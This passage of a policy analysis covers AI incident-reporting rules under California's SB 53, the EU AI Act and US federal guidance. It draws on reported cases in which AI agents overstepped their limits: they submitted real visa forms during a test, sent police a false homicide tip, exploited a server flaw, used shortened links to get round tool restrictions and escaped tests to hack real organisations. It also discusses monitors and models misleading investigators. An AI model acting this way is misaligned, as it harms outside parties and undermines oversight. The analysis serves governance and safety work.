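The task force was responding to a report that Anthropic had published the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee; and
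- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool Claude uses to fetch web pages.

Anthropic said the known cases had minimal real-world impact. It briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved.

Two of the forms attracted most of the attention. In one test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the practice site failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. This happened once in May and 19 times in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). All 20 applications were incomplete, and the department had processed none of them. In July, a model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

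No authority seems to have published a classification of these events, but the texts point fairly clearly to the following.

| Event | Federal guidance | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications | Control incident | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| False police tip | Control incident | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Commands run on a server through a flaw | Control incident | Not reportable | Reportable only if it amounts to a serious cybersecurity breach |
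| Shortened links | Control incident if "significant" | Not reportable | Not reportable |

The visa case is the clearest. The operator had set the task on a practice site, but the model filed forms with a government department, though nobody had told it to leave the site. Hoefer also thinks it looks like a control incident. It fails every test under SB 53 because it involved no injury, no catastrophic harm, no theft of model weights and no apparent deception of Anthropic, and deceiving the State Department does not count. It is not a serious incident under the EU Act either, because it led to none of the harms the Act lists.

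If officers had acted on the police tip and injured somebody during an arrest, Anthropic might have had to report a loss of control to California, even though the model's behaviour would have been the same. The shortened links might count as a deceptive technique against the developer, because a short link hides the address it leads to. But it would be hard to argue that they showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

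The single visa application in May was a precursor of the 19 in August, with the same cause and result. If someone had noticed it and made the test stop whenever the practice site failed to load, the later ones probably would not have happened. Near-miss reporting is supposed to provide this kind of warning, although here only people at Anthropic needed it.

Anthropic detected the Philadelphia tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months. Nearly all of that delay came before detection, so a 72-hour deadline counted from detection would have shortened it by a few days at most.

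### Where the proposals would draw the line

Mandatory near-miss reporting would put a country ahead of most others. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

GovAI published the most complete set of proposals in September, addressed to policymakers in the EU and the US states. It recommends that they

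- extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
- include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever is running it;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
- try out safe-harbour arrangements to encourage early and candid reports; and
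- make developers plan their fixes, check that they carry them out, and ensure that other companies learn the lessons.

This would extend reporting to earlier events and to earlier stages of a model's life. All of Anthropic's October cases would probably be reportable, depending on how a law defined a near miss. Lawmakers could now borrow the federal definition, which came out four weeks after the brief. The remaining recommendations matter because a wider definition alone would not have stopped OpenAI's test on 27 June, when staff already knew what the agents had done.

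OpenAI made a narrower request, asking California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, as Constantin reported. That would remove any doubt about where an incident has to happen, but it would not by itself change how much harm the incident has to do. With only that change, the visa applications, the police tip and most of what OpenAI's own agents did before and during the Hugging Face breach would still not have to be reported.

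California's government has since proposed going further in a report it prepared with outside experts and released on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations. One is to expand safety incident reporting, but the summary does not specify which events would become reportable. Others would require independent testing at every stage of training and deployment, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The shutdown power could matter more than expanded reporting, since the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to act on the reports it already receives.

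*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system, explaining why it does not threaten national security. Any event that weakens a claim in that case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours of discovering it. For example, if the case stated that agents cannot reach the internet from a test environment, the developer would have to report an agent that did so, even if it caused no harm.

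This rule makes failures hard to dismiss when they happen, because the developer has decided in advance which ones matter. But a developer could protect itself by making few or vague claims, so somebody would have to review the case. A case written just before release would also come too late for incidents in training. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* presents the rule as a compromise between missed threats and unnecessary alarms, and adds that a complicated definition causes delays while a company works out whether it applies.

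Lawmakers could combine some of these ideas by requiring reports of a short list of events and leaving other near misses to a looser, continuing exchange among developers, researchers and officials. The list could include an agent reaching a network its operator had closed to it, gaining administrator control without permission, or acting on a real outside system during a test. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from its May workshop, already separates formal incident reports from this kind of information sharing. Aviation similarly separates compulsory notifications from voluntary reports to NASA.

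### Finding the few reports that matter

One objection to a wider trigger is that it would overwhelm officials with trivial reports. In a hypothetical example, an agency receives 2,000 reports a year, of which 20 (1%) are important. Its screening method catches 90% of the important reports and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important | 18 | 2 | 20 |
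| Unimportant | 198 | 1,782 | 1,980 |
| Total | 216 | 1,784 | 2,000 |

Although the screen is quite accurate, only one flagged report in twelve is important, because unimportant reports outnumbered important ones 99 to 1 before screening.

The 216 flagged reports are still manageable. At four hours each, they would take one specialist 864 hours, or about five months. Reading all 2,000 reports would take about four years. The bigger problem is that nobody looks again at the two important reports that were not flagged.

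A second, equally accurate screen would leave about 16 important reports and 20 false alarms, so nearly half of what reached the specialist would be worth reading. But it would lose another two important reports. These figures also hold only if the two screens make their mistakes independently, which they probably wouldn't if both used the same AI model.

A better approach would be to receive fewer unimportant reports. Suppose a more precise definition cut the total from 2,000 to 200 and still covered all 20 important events. The original screen would then give 18 true alarms and 18 false ones. The NRC is in roughly this position, since more than a third of the nuclear reports that passed its screening in 2024 were precursors. It also has decades of experience deciding what plants should report, which no AI regulator has yet.

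Companies can do much of the sorting before they report anything to the government. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' actions. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those and found the four serious incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity, so a regulator would have needed to hear about only those four.

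But using one AI model to check others is risky, and the federal guidance cautions against relying on it alone. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on this method because there is so much data, Johnson reports. A government agency could reduce the risk by having people read a random sample of the reports the screen rejects. In the example above, reading 200 of the 1,784 rejected reports would probably not find either of the two missed ones, but it would reveal a screen that was missing dozens.

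Hoefer also argues for collecting reports that lead nowhere, because over time they could show which behaviours look alarming in tests but rarely progress towards harm. An agency could then use them to improve its screen, but only if someone follows up enough reports to find out what happened.

### Incidents that nobody reports

Too few reports may be a bigger problem than too many. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed that their models escaped from tests and hacked real organisations or websites. According to Johnson, many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. Their figure is a guess, but they know how little monitoring there was.

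Anthropic's experience suggests that much of the gap comes from companies not checking their records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the company began reviewing its records in response to OpenAI's disclosure in July. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found those transcripts in August, seven months after the incident, while assembling data that METR had requested.

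To uncover such incidents sooner, a law would have to require developers to make a reasonable search for them as well as report them. For example, it could require a yearly review of all tests in which an agent could have reached the internet, and have an auditor check that the review was complete. This would be expensive for a small developer, but it seems fair to ask of the handful of companies that SB 53 covers, which apparently can scan hundreds of millions of transcripts within weeks.

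The federal guidance asks developers to set up channels through which affected people can report incidents to them. A police department that receives a strange tip can use such a channel only if it can tell that an AI agent sent the tip and whose agent it was. GovAI's recommendation on tracing agents therefore matters for reporting. If agents had carried a reliable identifier, Philadelphia police could have contacted Anthropic in July instead of hearing from it in October.

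### Candour and liability

A company that finds a problem has to decide how much to write down. A useful report explains what failed, when the company discovered it and which safeguards fell short. As Hoefer points out, the same facts would help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor show what the company knew and when. Two weeks after he wrote this, California used OpenAI's own admissions in its lawsuit against the company.

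The federal government has made it harder to get candid reports. According to Cross, the task force told companies in the same statement to disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents and to cooperate with law enforcement. Both demands are reasonable, but together they encourage companies to report cautiously and disclose as little as possible. The FAA addressed a similar problem in 1975 by having NASA receive pilots' reports. NIST could perhaps receive reports about AI, since it sets standards and does not punish anyone, but it would have to withhold identifying details from agencies that do punish companies.

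Protecting companies from penalties is easier to justify for near misses, because without a company's report the government would probably never have learned about the fault or imposed a penalty. The objection that companies do not deserve protection for endangering others is stronger where somebody has been harmed.

Silence has risks for a company as well, as Cruise discovered, but mainly when outsiders are in a position to find out what happened.

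### Designing a safe harbour

GovAI recommends a pilot, which is sensible, because the details of a safe harbour determine whether it encourages honesty or just excuses carelessness. The terms of the pilots' waiver are a good starting point. An AI version might protect a company from regulatory fines for a near miss if

- it reported within a fixed time of when it learned of the event or should have learned of it;
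- the report was complete as far as the company knew, and the company preserved the logs;
- the event involved no crime or recklessness by the company and did no serious harm; and
- the company fixed the fault and had not reported the same one before.

Some of the hardest cases would depend on the words "should have learned". Anthropic told the police within days of detecting the false tip, but a regulator could argue that a careful company would have spotted it in July. A strict reading would encourage monitoring, but it would also make protection uncertain for companies that search old records and find something embarrassing. A compromise would protect anything found in a company's first full review and apply the stricter test from then on.

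Protection should also end if the company continues the activity it reported, so that a report can't excuse later harm. If OpenAI had reported its agents' takeover of a server on 27 June and let the test continue, a good rule would have excused the takeover but not any damage the agents did afterwards.

The rule would also have to specify how the report can be used. The simplest arrangement is to bar regulators from using it as evidence against the company but let them prove the same facts from logs or witnesses. People harmed by an incident could still sue. This would disappoint companies, since a lawsuit can cost far more than a regulator's fine. Waiving SB 53's $1 million penalty is worth very little to a company with billions in revenue.

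A broader promise would have to come from more than one government. California could limit its own Attorney General's use of reports, but it could not bind New York, federal prosecutors or the European Commission, and the agencies that wrote the federal guidance cannot stop a state from suing. Congress could set a single rule for the United States. Until it does, a company that reports candidly to one authority has to assume that the others may eventually read the report.

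## Whether the definitions still work for new AI architectures

Lawmakers in the EU and the American states wrote their reporting requirements when nearly all the most capable AI systems were large language models. Language models still lead in December 2026, and many researchers expect them to keep improving. Others think AI will need a different design, because a language model learns mostly from text, normally stops learning when training ends, and needs far more examples than a person to pick up a skill. It is too early to tell who is right. But if a reporting law works for only one design and the industry moves to another, reports could stop coming in without anyone realising why.

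### What else researchers are building

One alternative is the *world model*, a network that predicts how a situation will change after a given action. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and could plan a robot arm's movements. Yann LeCun, the best-known advocate of this approach, later left Meta to found a company devoted to it. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4, also from 2025, learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft by practising inside its own world model.

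Other groups want models that keep learning. Google researchers proposed Nested Learning in November 2025 as a way to add knowledge without erasing what the model learned earlier. *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, from January 2026, describes a model that keeps training on a problem while trying to solve it. Samsung's Tiny Recursive Model has only 7 million weights but beat much larger language models on some visual puzzles. Researchers at Google DeepMind have suggested that general ability might first appear in a network of smaller agents.

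Definitions tied to one technology tend to become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues observe that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a set of categories drawn up before the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

### One event, five systems

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network without being told to and switches off some equipment, seriously injuring a patient. If the agent runs on a language model that a large company trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and sells in California and the EU, the company has to report the event to both. California would count it as a loss of control that caused bodily injury, and the EU would count it as serious harm to someone's health. Under the voluntary federal guidance, it is a control incident.

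The table keeps the event the same and changes the system.

| System | EU duty on model providers | California's SB 53 | Federal guidance (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As capable as today's best, with a tenth of the training compute | Developer reports if the model is above 10<sup>25</sup> or the Commission has designated it | No duty | Control incident |
| Keeps learning after release | Developer reports, but may struggle to find the cause | Developer reports if the total compute exceeds 10<sup>26</sup> | Control incident |
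| Small models from several developers, working together | No duty unless the Commission has designated one of the models | No duty | Control incident if one operator runs them all, otherwise unclear |
| Plans with a world model and writes no readable reasoning | Depends on whether it counts as general-purpose | Depends on the same question and on compute | Control incident |
| Openly released and run on private machines | Developer of a covered model reports if it finds out | Developer of a covered model reports if it finds out | Control incident if the agent broke limits its user had set |

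New York and Illinois have nearly the same list of incidents as California, so the results there should be similar. From December 2027, the EU's separate duty for high-risk systems will cover some cases that its duty for models misses, because the high-risk duty depends on how a system is used rather than on compute.

### The same ability for a tenth of the compute

Outsiders can only estimate how much compute the best models took. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associates leading models with about 10<sup>27</sup> operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Vladimir Nesov, in a LessWrong reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, uses 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> for Claude Fable 5.0. A tenth of those figures is 10<sup>26</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which both exceed the EU's threshold but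 not California's.

Unlike California's law, the EU AI Act also lets regulators cover models below its compute threshold. Under Article 51, the test for systemic risk is "high-impact capabilities", and exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. The provider of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, though it may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach, which the Act presumes is wide once the model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

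Designation is circular, though. The Commission or the panel needs a reason to look at a particular model, and a serious incident would be a strong one, but the developer has no duty under Article 55 to report it until the model is designated.

More developers will probably slip under both lines as methods improve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If a model takes C operations today and the amount needed for the same ability falls by a factor of r each year, a developer can match it at a threshold T after

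log(C / T) / log(r) years

If C is 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> and we assume a threefold fall each year, the result is one year for California's threshold and about three years for the EU's. A sixfold fall gives about seven months for California's and just under two years for the EU's.

### Claude models below California's line

Some of the best models may already fall below the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer operations than that. They included models that set new performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*).

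Anthropic almost certainly remains a frontier developer under SB 53, because "most" leaves room for a few models above the line. Nesov thinks the Mythos and Fable models are probably above it. But developers must report only critical safety incidents that involve their frontier models. SB 53 encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving their other general-purpose models. So if a Claude model below the line caused the hospital incident, Anthropic would not have to tell California, while the developer of a slightly less capable model above the line would have 15 days to report the same incident.

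SB 53's method of counting compute doesn't obviously change this. The total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task) and other material modifications, as well as integer operations. backslashN relays a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that Kaplan's figure includes the later stages of training. If it had covered only the first stage, the full totals might have been over the threshold.

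A rough calculation suggests that the figure is plausible. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active weight per token, a token being a short piece of text. Nesov guesses that the Claude Opus 4 models might have about 450 billion active weights and 60 training tokens for each, which makes 27 trillion tokens:

6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>

If the first stage of training used about 7.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, later stages could use about 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> more before the model reached California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. The first stage alone would be more than seven times the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, so the same incident could be reportable in the EU but not in California.

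Compute inherited from earlier versions, or training data written by a larger model, could still push a model over the compute threshold. Suppose a company trains a base model with 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, then adds 10<sup>25</sup> of reinforcement learning for one release and another 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> for the next. Under SB 53, the later release totals 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> because the earlier training counts too. A company that counted only the new work would get a much smaller number. For data written by a larger model, a recital to the EU Act counts the computing used to produce it, but SB 53 doesn't mention it. A developer could therefore train a smaller model on a larger model's answers and argue that only the smaller model's own training counts in California.

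Anthropic has disclosed more than SB 53's compute threshold requires. It published the visa and police-tip cases, which SB 53 apparently wouldn't have covered at any model size. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes a plan to bring in outside evaluators who would, among other things, report incidents. That is to Anthropic's credit, but it can change its mind. A rival below the threshold may never start, because SB 53 places no duty on a developer that has never attempted a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

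### Replacing compute with another measure

Compute also misses differences between models at any one time. Kaplan discusses *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, Radar Digital reports. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. Companies tested these models in different ways, so the gaps are approximate, but they illustrate how ability can come from a stage of training that a single measure leaves out.

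OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies use loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits on development. Loss would probably be worse than compute for deciding which models incident reporting should cover. Loss in this sense exists only for models that predict text, whereas anyone with the records can count the operations used to train a world model. Kaplan would rather combine tests of the finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much of the work on new systems AI is doing. Those tests suit a wider range of designs, but nobody can run them until the model is finished, and the training incidents at OpenAI in May 2026 happened before then.

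### A system that keeps learning

A compute threshold is easiest to apply when training ends. Suppose a company releases a model trained with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and all its copies pool what they learn, using another 10<sup>23</sup> operations a day. The total reaches the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in California's SB 53 after 200 days, though the company releases nothing that day and may not be counting. If each customer's copy instead learns separately on the customer's computers, the total may never reach the threshold, because SB 53 counts modifications made by the developer. The EU's recital refers to improvements before deployment, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a provider's later development as part of the same model.

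Even if the law covers the system, theft and tampering are harder to define. A thief can copy the weights at any moment, and the copy will work. But SB 53 also lists unauthorised modification of the weights, and this system continually modifies its own. If a user teaches it something dangerous in an ordinary conversation, somebody has to decide whether the company had authorised that change.

The developer may also lose the evidence. By the time the developer hears about the hospital, the version that broke in no longer exists, so nobody can rerun the incident to find out how likely it was to end worse. The EU's rules for high-risk systems forbid changes that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, and leaving this system switched on could break that rule. The developer could save copies. If the model has a trillion weights at two bytes each, one copy takes 2 terabytes, and hourly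 copies for 15 days take 720 terabytes. A large company can afford that for one shared model, but not for a million customers who each have a diverging version. It would then have to save only the changes or take copies much less often.

### Many small models

Forty models trained with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations each use 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> in total, twice California's threshold. But California and the EU both count compute separately for each model, and each of the forty is at half the EU's threshold. The Commission could designate one of them, but its criteria concern a single model's abilities and reach, and each model may be unremarkable by itself.

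The incident may be just as hard to attribute to anyone. For example, one firm's agent might collect leaked passwords to warn their owners, while a second firm's agent checks whether accounts are secure and a third firm's agent looks for spare computing power. By exchanging messages, the three could get into the hospital's systems together, even though each did roughly what its owner wanted. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the memory systems of today's agents may not keep enough of a record for investigators.

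The hospital would know that something had happened. In the EU, it would probably have to report a cyberattack under NIS2, but that report would go to cybersecurity authorities. It might not mention AI, because the hospital may not know that agents were responsible.

### A planner that writes nothing down

A system with a world model can plan by predicting where each of many sequences of actions would lead, scoring the results against a goal, carrying out the first step of the best sequence, and then repeating the process. It can do all of this without producing any text that a person could read.

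Such a system might not count as general-purpose. SB 53 applies to models trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A developer could argue that a model that outputs only robot movements or computer commands doesn't fit this definition. The Commission's guidelines treat the ability to produce language, or to turn text into images or video, as an indication, though not a conclusive one, that a model is general-purpose. A world model that predicts in its own internal code would lack that ability.

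If the law does cover the planner, the deception trigger is the hardest to apply. The monitoring of written reasoning that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face breach would not work here, because the planner does not reason in writing. A developer might see only that a robot took a route out of a camera's view, which could be because it was avoiding the camera or because the route was shorter. The developer may be able to inspect the goal and the scores, and perhaps turn some of the predicted scenes into pictures. If the robot takes a longer route whenever a camera is on, that is decent evidence of deception. But finding this out takes an experiment, and until then the company can say in good faith that it has not discovered any deception.

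### An open system on private machines

A developer that publishes its model is still subject to the law. The EU Act relaxes some duties for open models, but not for those with systemic risk, and SB 53 has no exception for open models. However, the developer has no logs of what happens on other people's computers, so it may never learn of an incident.

A person who downloads an open-weight model and runs it for personal use has no duty to report incidents either. SB 53 applies to those who train frontier models, and the EU's rules for deployers exclude personal, non-professional use. A reporting trigger based on theft of the weights would not help, because anyone can already download them.

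In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*). If someone released such a worm, its victims and the security firms they hire would be the first to notice it. The public can file reports through California's portal, but most victims could not tell which model powered the worm.

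### How well the triggers carry over

In the hospital case, the injury was never in doubt. Where nobody had to report it, this was usually because the law didn't cover the system or the developer couldn't see what had happened. Harm triggers work very well across different designs, as the US crash-reporting order has shown with cars. But if the agent had got into the hospital's network and done nothing else, no harm trigger would have applied to any of the five systems.

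Component triggers can apply much earlier, in principle on the day of a theft, but only to systems that have the component and keep it secret. They work for the cheap language model, apply less clearly to the one that keeps learning, and fail for the open one. A lawmaker could widen the wording from "model weights" to whatever someone would need to copy to reproduce the system's abilities. That would also cover a learning system's stored memories, which may matter as much as its weights, but it would cause more disputes about which components count.

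Behaviour triggers can catch an agent that gains unauthorised access to a system but does nothing there. To apply one, a company needs a stated task and a way to detect departures from it. Language-model agents usually get their task in words, and monitors can compare their actions with it. A planner may have only a goal and a score, so its operator has to state separately what it must not do. If a system keeps learning after release, its release tests gradually become outdated, and the operator has to keep checking that the old limits still hold. Groups of agents with different owners are the hardest case, because each owner states a task for one agent and nobody states one for the whole group.

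A reporting trigger is easier to apply to new architectures if it depends only on what a system does, not why. An operator can use a log at the network's edge to record that an agent entered a network it had closed, whether the agent writes out its reasoning, consults a world model or consists of forty smaller agents. Deciding whether the agent meant to deceive requires some understanding of how it works, which developers would have to work out again for every new design. California's deception trigger depends on intent, so it is less durable than the EU Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which is fairly close to a test of behavior alone.

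### Does the federal wording assume a language model?

The federal definition of a control incident depends on the meaning of "SI agent". NIST, NSA and CISA describe agents as systems that "typically consist of at least one generative SI model" plus software that gives it tools. A world-model planner might not be generative in the usual sense, so it could appear to fall outside the definition.

But "typically" describes the common case without making it a condition. The definition centers on a system that can interact with an environment, receive information and act by itself "in service of a specified goal", which a planner plainly does. The agencies also allow for systems made up of several sub-agents, and their examples include an agent moving physical machinery. The definition has no compute threshold. A legislature that turned it into a reporting duty would do better to drop the sentence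 about generative models, since a company's lawyers would try to use that sentence to avoid reporting.

Other terms would be harder to apply. A system that keeps learning and looks for useful things to do may not have a specified goal. "Operator" is singular, but the collective has several. The agencies also exclude actions that an "adversarial source" directed. If one firm's agent requests a password from another firm's agent and nobody told it to, it is hard to say whether the first agent is an adversary or part of the same incident. And if a person runs an open model at home and sets no limits, the agent has none to break.

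The practices attached to the definition are somewhat more tied to current technology. One, for example, is for operators to watch for channels through which an agent could copy model weights. These practices are easy to revise because changes to guidance don't require a vote.

### Reporting beyond frontier models

Matias and Zhang argue, in response to New York's law, that compute thresholds cannot account for AI agents. They would judge risk by a system's autonomy, the setting it works in and the tools it can use. They add that open models keep developers from seeing incidents, so reporting should cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that build and run agents. By early 2026, they write, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and half of the downloaded agents were meant for unconstrained environments.

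They also warn that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. Any reporting scheme that relies on asking the system what it did could therefore collect false answers.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) already makes part of this argument. Its findings state that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be needed.

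People who want a narrow scope worry mainly about cost. In October Sacks objected to a federal bill drafted by Anthropic, which treats models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes the objection that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". At the end of November Sacks added that such a threshold would burden smaller developers and so favour the richest laboratories. The worry is reasonable for audits and safety frameworks, which need staff. The supporting claim that 10<sup>25</sup> is about a hundred times below the leading models looks weaker since Kaplan's disclosure four days later, because if some record-setting models took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold is within a factor of ten of them.

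There is also a practical case for a narrow scope. A person with a downloaded model cannot write a root cause analysis, and an agency that has to follow up with thousands of small firms will have less time for the few that run a million agents at once. If 100,000 agent tools were in scope and 1% had a reportable event each year, the agency would receive a thousand reports a year, many from people who had never filed one and had kept no logs.

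Most of this conflict goes away if lawmakers set different thresholds for different duties. SB 53 already does this in a small way, because every frontier developer must report incidents but only those with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a safety framework. A legislature could go further by keeping the compute threshold for audits and frameworks, while requiring a short incident report from any business whose agents can act on outside systems above some scale, measured in users or in agents running at once. That would cover the cheap model, the planner, and any firms in the collective that were big enough. It would cover almost none of the private machines, for which reports from victims and security companies are probably the best available source.

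### Keeping the definitions up to date

According to a July 2025 analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation to keep pace with technology. The final law replaced this with an annual review by the state's Department of Technology, which can only recommend changes. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, lists this as a weakness of the law as a national model. California's legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year and can fairly easily fix an outdated number. Congress would probably take much longer, so a federal law would have a greater need for an agency that can amend its definitions.

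The EU's rules are more flexible about compute but not about incidents. The Commission can change the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold and the criteria for designation through delegated acts, which are secondary laws that take effect unless the Parliament or the member states block them. Changing the definition of a serious incident would take a new law like the Digital Omnibus. If the Commission lowered the threshold, more developers would have to report deaths and breakdowns, but near misses still wouldn't count as serious incidents.

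California is likely to revisit its law soon. The state's November review also called for baseline safety standards for *all* AI developers, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). On 7 December Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would lower SB 53's threshold to 10<sup>25</sup> operations (Mowshowitz, *RTFB*, 2026). That would probably bring many of Anthropic's 2026 models under the duty to report. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then in about two years a developer could match a model that now takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations without crossing the new threshold.

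## Whether reportable events would come before a catastrophe

Even a law that covers every AI design gives no warning if nothing reportable happens before the catastrophe. People who propose incident reporting as an early-warning system assume that before an AI system causes a catastrophe, there will be lesser events that share some of the catastrophe's causes, that someone can see, and that meet a legal trigger for reporting.

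Incident reporting can warn of a catastrophe only if an earlier event is relevant to it, is noticed, and is reportable. On the day before a disaster, an AI company's records will contain thousands of bugs, wrong answers and customer complaints, nearly all of them irrelevant. A relevant event may happen on a server that nobody monitors. Even a relevant event that staff notice may not be reportable, like the signs that OpenAI's staff noticed before the Hugging Face breach.

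### Heinrich's triangle

The best-known argument for the claim dates from 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, an American pioneer of industrial safety, estimated that out of every 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers usually draw this as a triangle, with the harmless accidents at the base. Heinrich also held that harmless and serious accidents mostly have the same causes. If so, a company that studies its harmless accidents has about 300 chances to find the cause of each major injury.

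In *Incident Reporting*, Chris Johnson uses the ratio to explain why incidents are worth reporting, and calls it contentious but good enough for "general ball-park figures". According to *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015), accident statistics in most countries form some kind of pyramid.

Past disasters also seem to fit the claim that reportable events would come before a catastrophe. Another crew had made the same mistaken descent six weeks before the TWA crash, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse before one did at Three Mile Island, and the Lion Air jet had shown the same fault the evening before it crashed.

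Reportable events may also come before a catastrophe because companies deploy AI gradually. They test a system, release it to some customers, and give it more tools and permissions as they come to trust it, so faults can appear while the stakes are low. This worked with Avride, whose self-driving cars had mostly minor crashes, with safety monitors on board, before the recall. But gradual deployment gives warning only if the company waits long enough at each stage for faults to appear. It is also more typical of public releases than of work inside a laboratory, where an unreleased model may get powerful tools and weak safeguards from the start, as one did at OpenAI.

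### Problems with the ratio

Nobody can check Heinrich's numbers, because the original data are missing. In *Reviewing Heinrich*, Manuele (2011) compared the four editions of Heinrich's book and found that the meaning of the ratio changed. In the first edition, all 330 accidents have the same cause. In the second, they are only similar, and by the third they also involve the same person. Manuele gives the example of a builder who backs into an unguarded hole on the tenth floor. Taken literally, the ratio implies that the builder has a ten in eleven chance of escaping unhurt.

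The top of Heinrich's triangle also includes many injuries that were nowhere near fatal, because he counted an injury as major if somebody reported it to an insurer or the state compensation authority. People who quote the ratio as one death for every 300 near misses have misread it.

Manuele cites US insurance data that contradict a fixed ratio, under which halving minor accidents would halve serious ones. Between 1999 and 2003, compensation claims of $10,000 to $50,000 fell about a third as much as claims below $2,000, and claims above $50,000 fell about a fifth as much. A company could therefore greatly reduce minor injuries while making much less progress on severe ones.

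Minor and fatal accidents may often have different causes. *Fatal and non fatal occupational accidents* compared 20 fatal accidents with 79 other serious ones and found that they differed in both type and contributing factors, though the sample was small and included no near misses. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) found no discernible link between the rate of recordable injuries and deaths in 17 years of construction data. That rate counts a cut needing four stitches the same as a death and leaves out near misses, which may help explain the result.

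In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang found that major US airlines with more non-fatal incidents had slightly *lower* passenger death rates. The correlation was −0.10 for incidents and −0.34 for serious non-fatal accidents. Fatal crashes were so rare that, over a similar period, chance could explain the differences in death rates between the largest airlines, so the correlations do not show that accidents make an airline safer. They are a good reason not to rank airlines by their incident counts, but they do not show that a particular incident is useless as a warning. Barnett and Wang say that safety staff must learn whatever they can from every event.

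### Evidence from 27,446 mines

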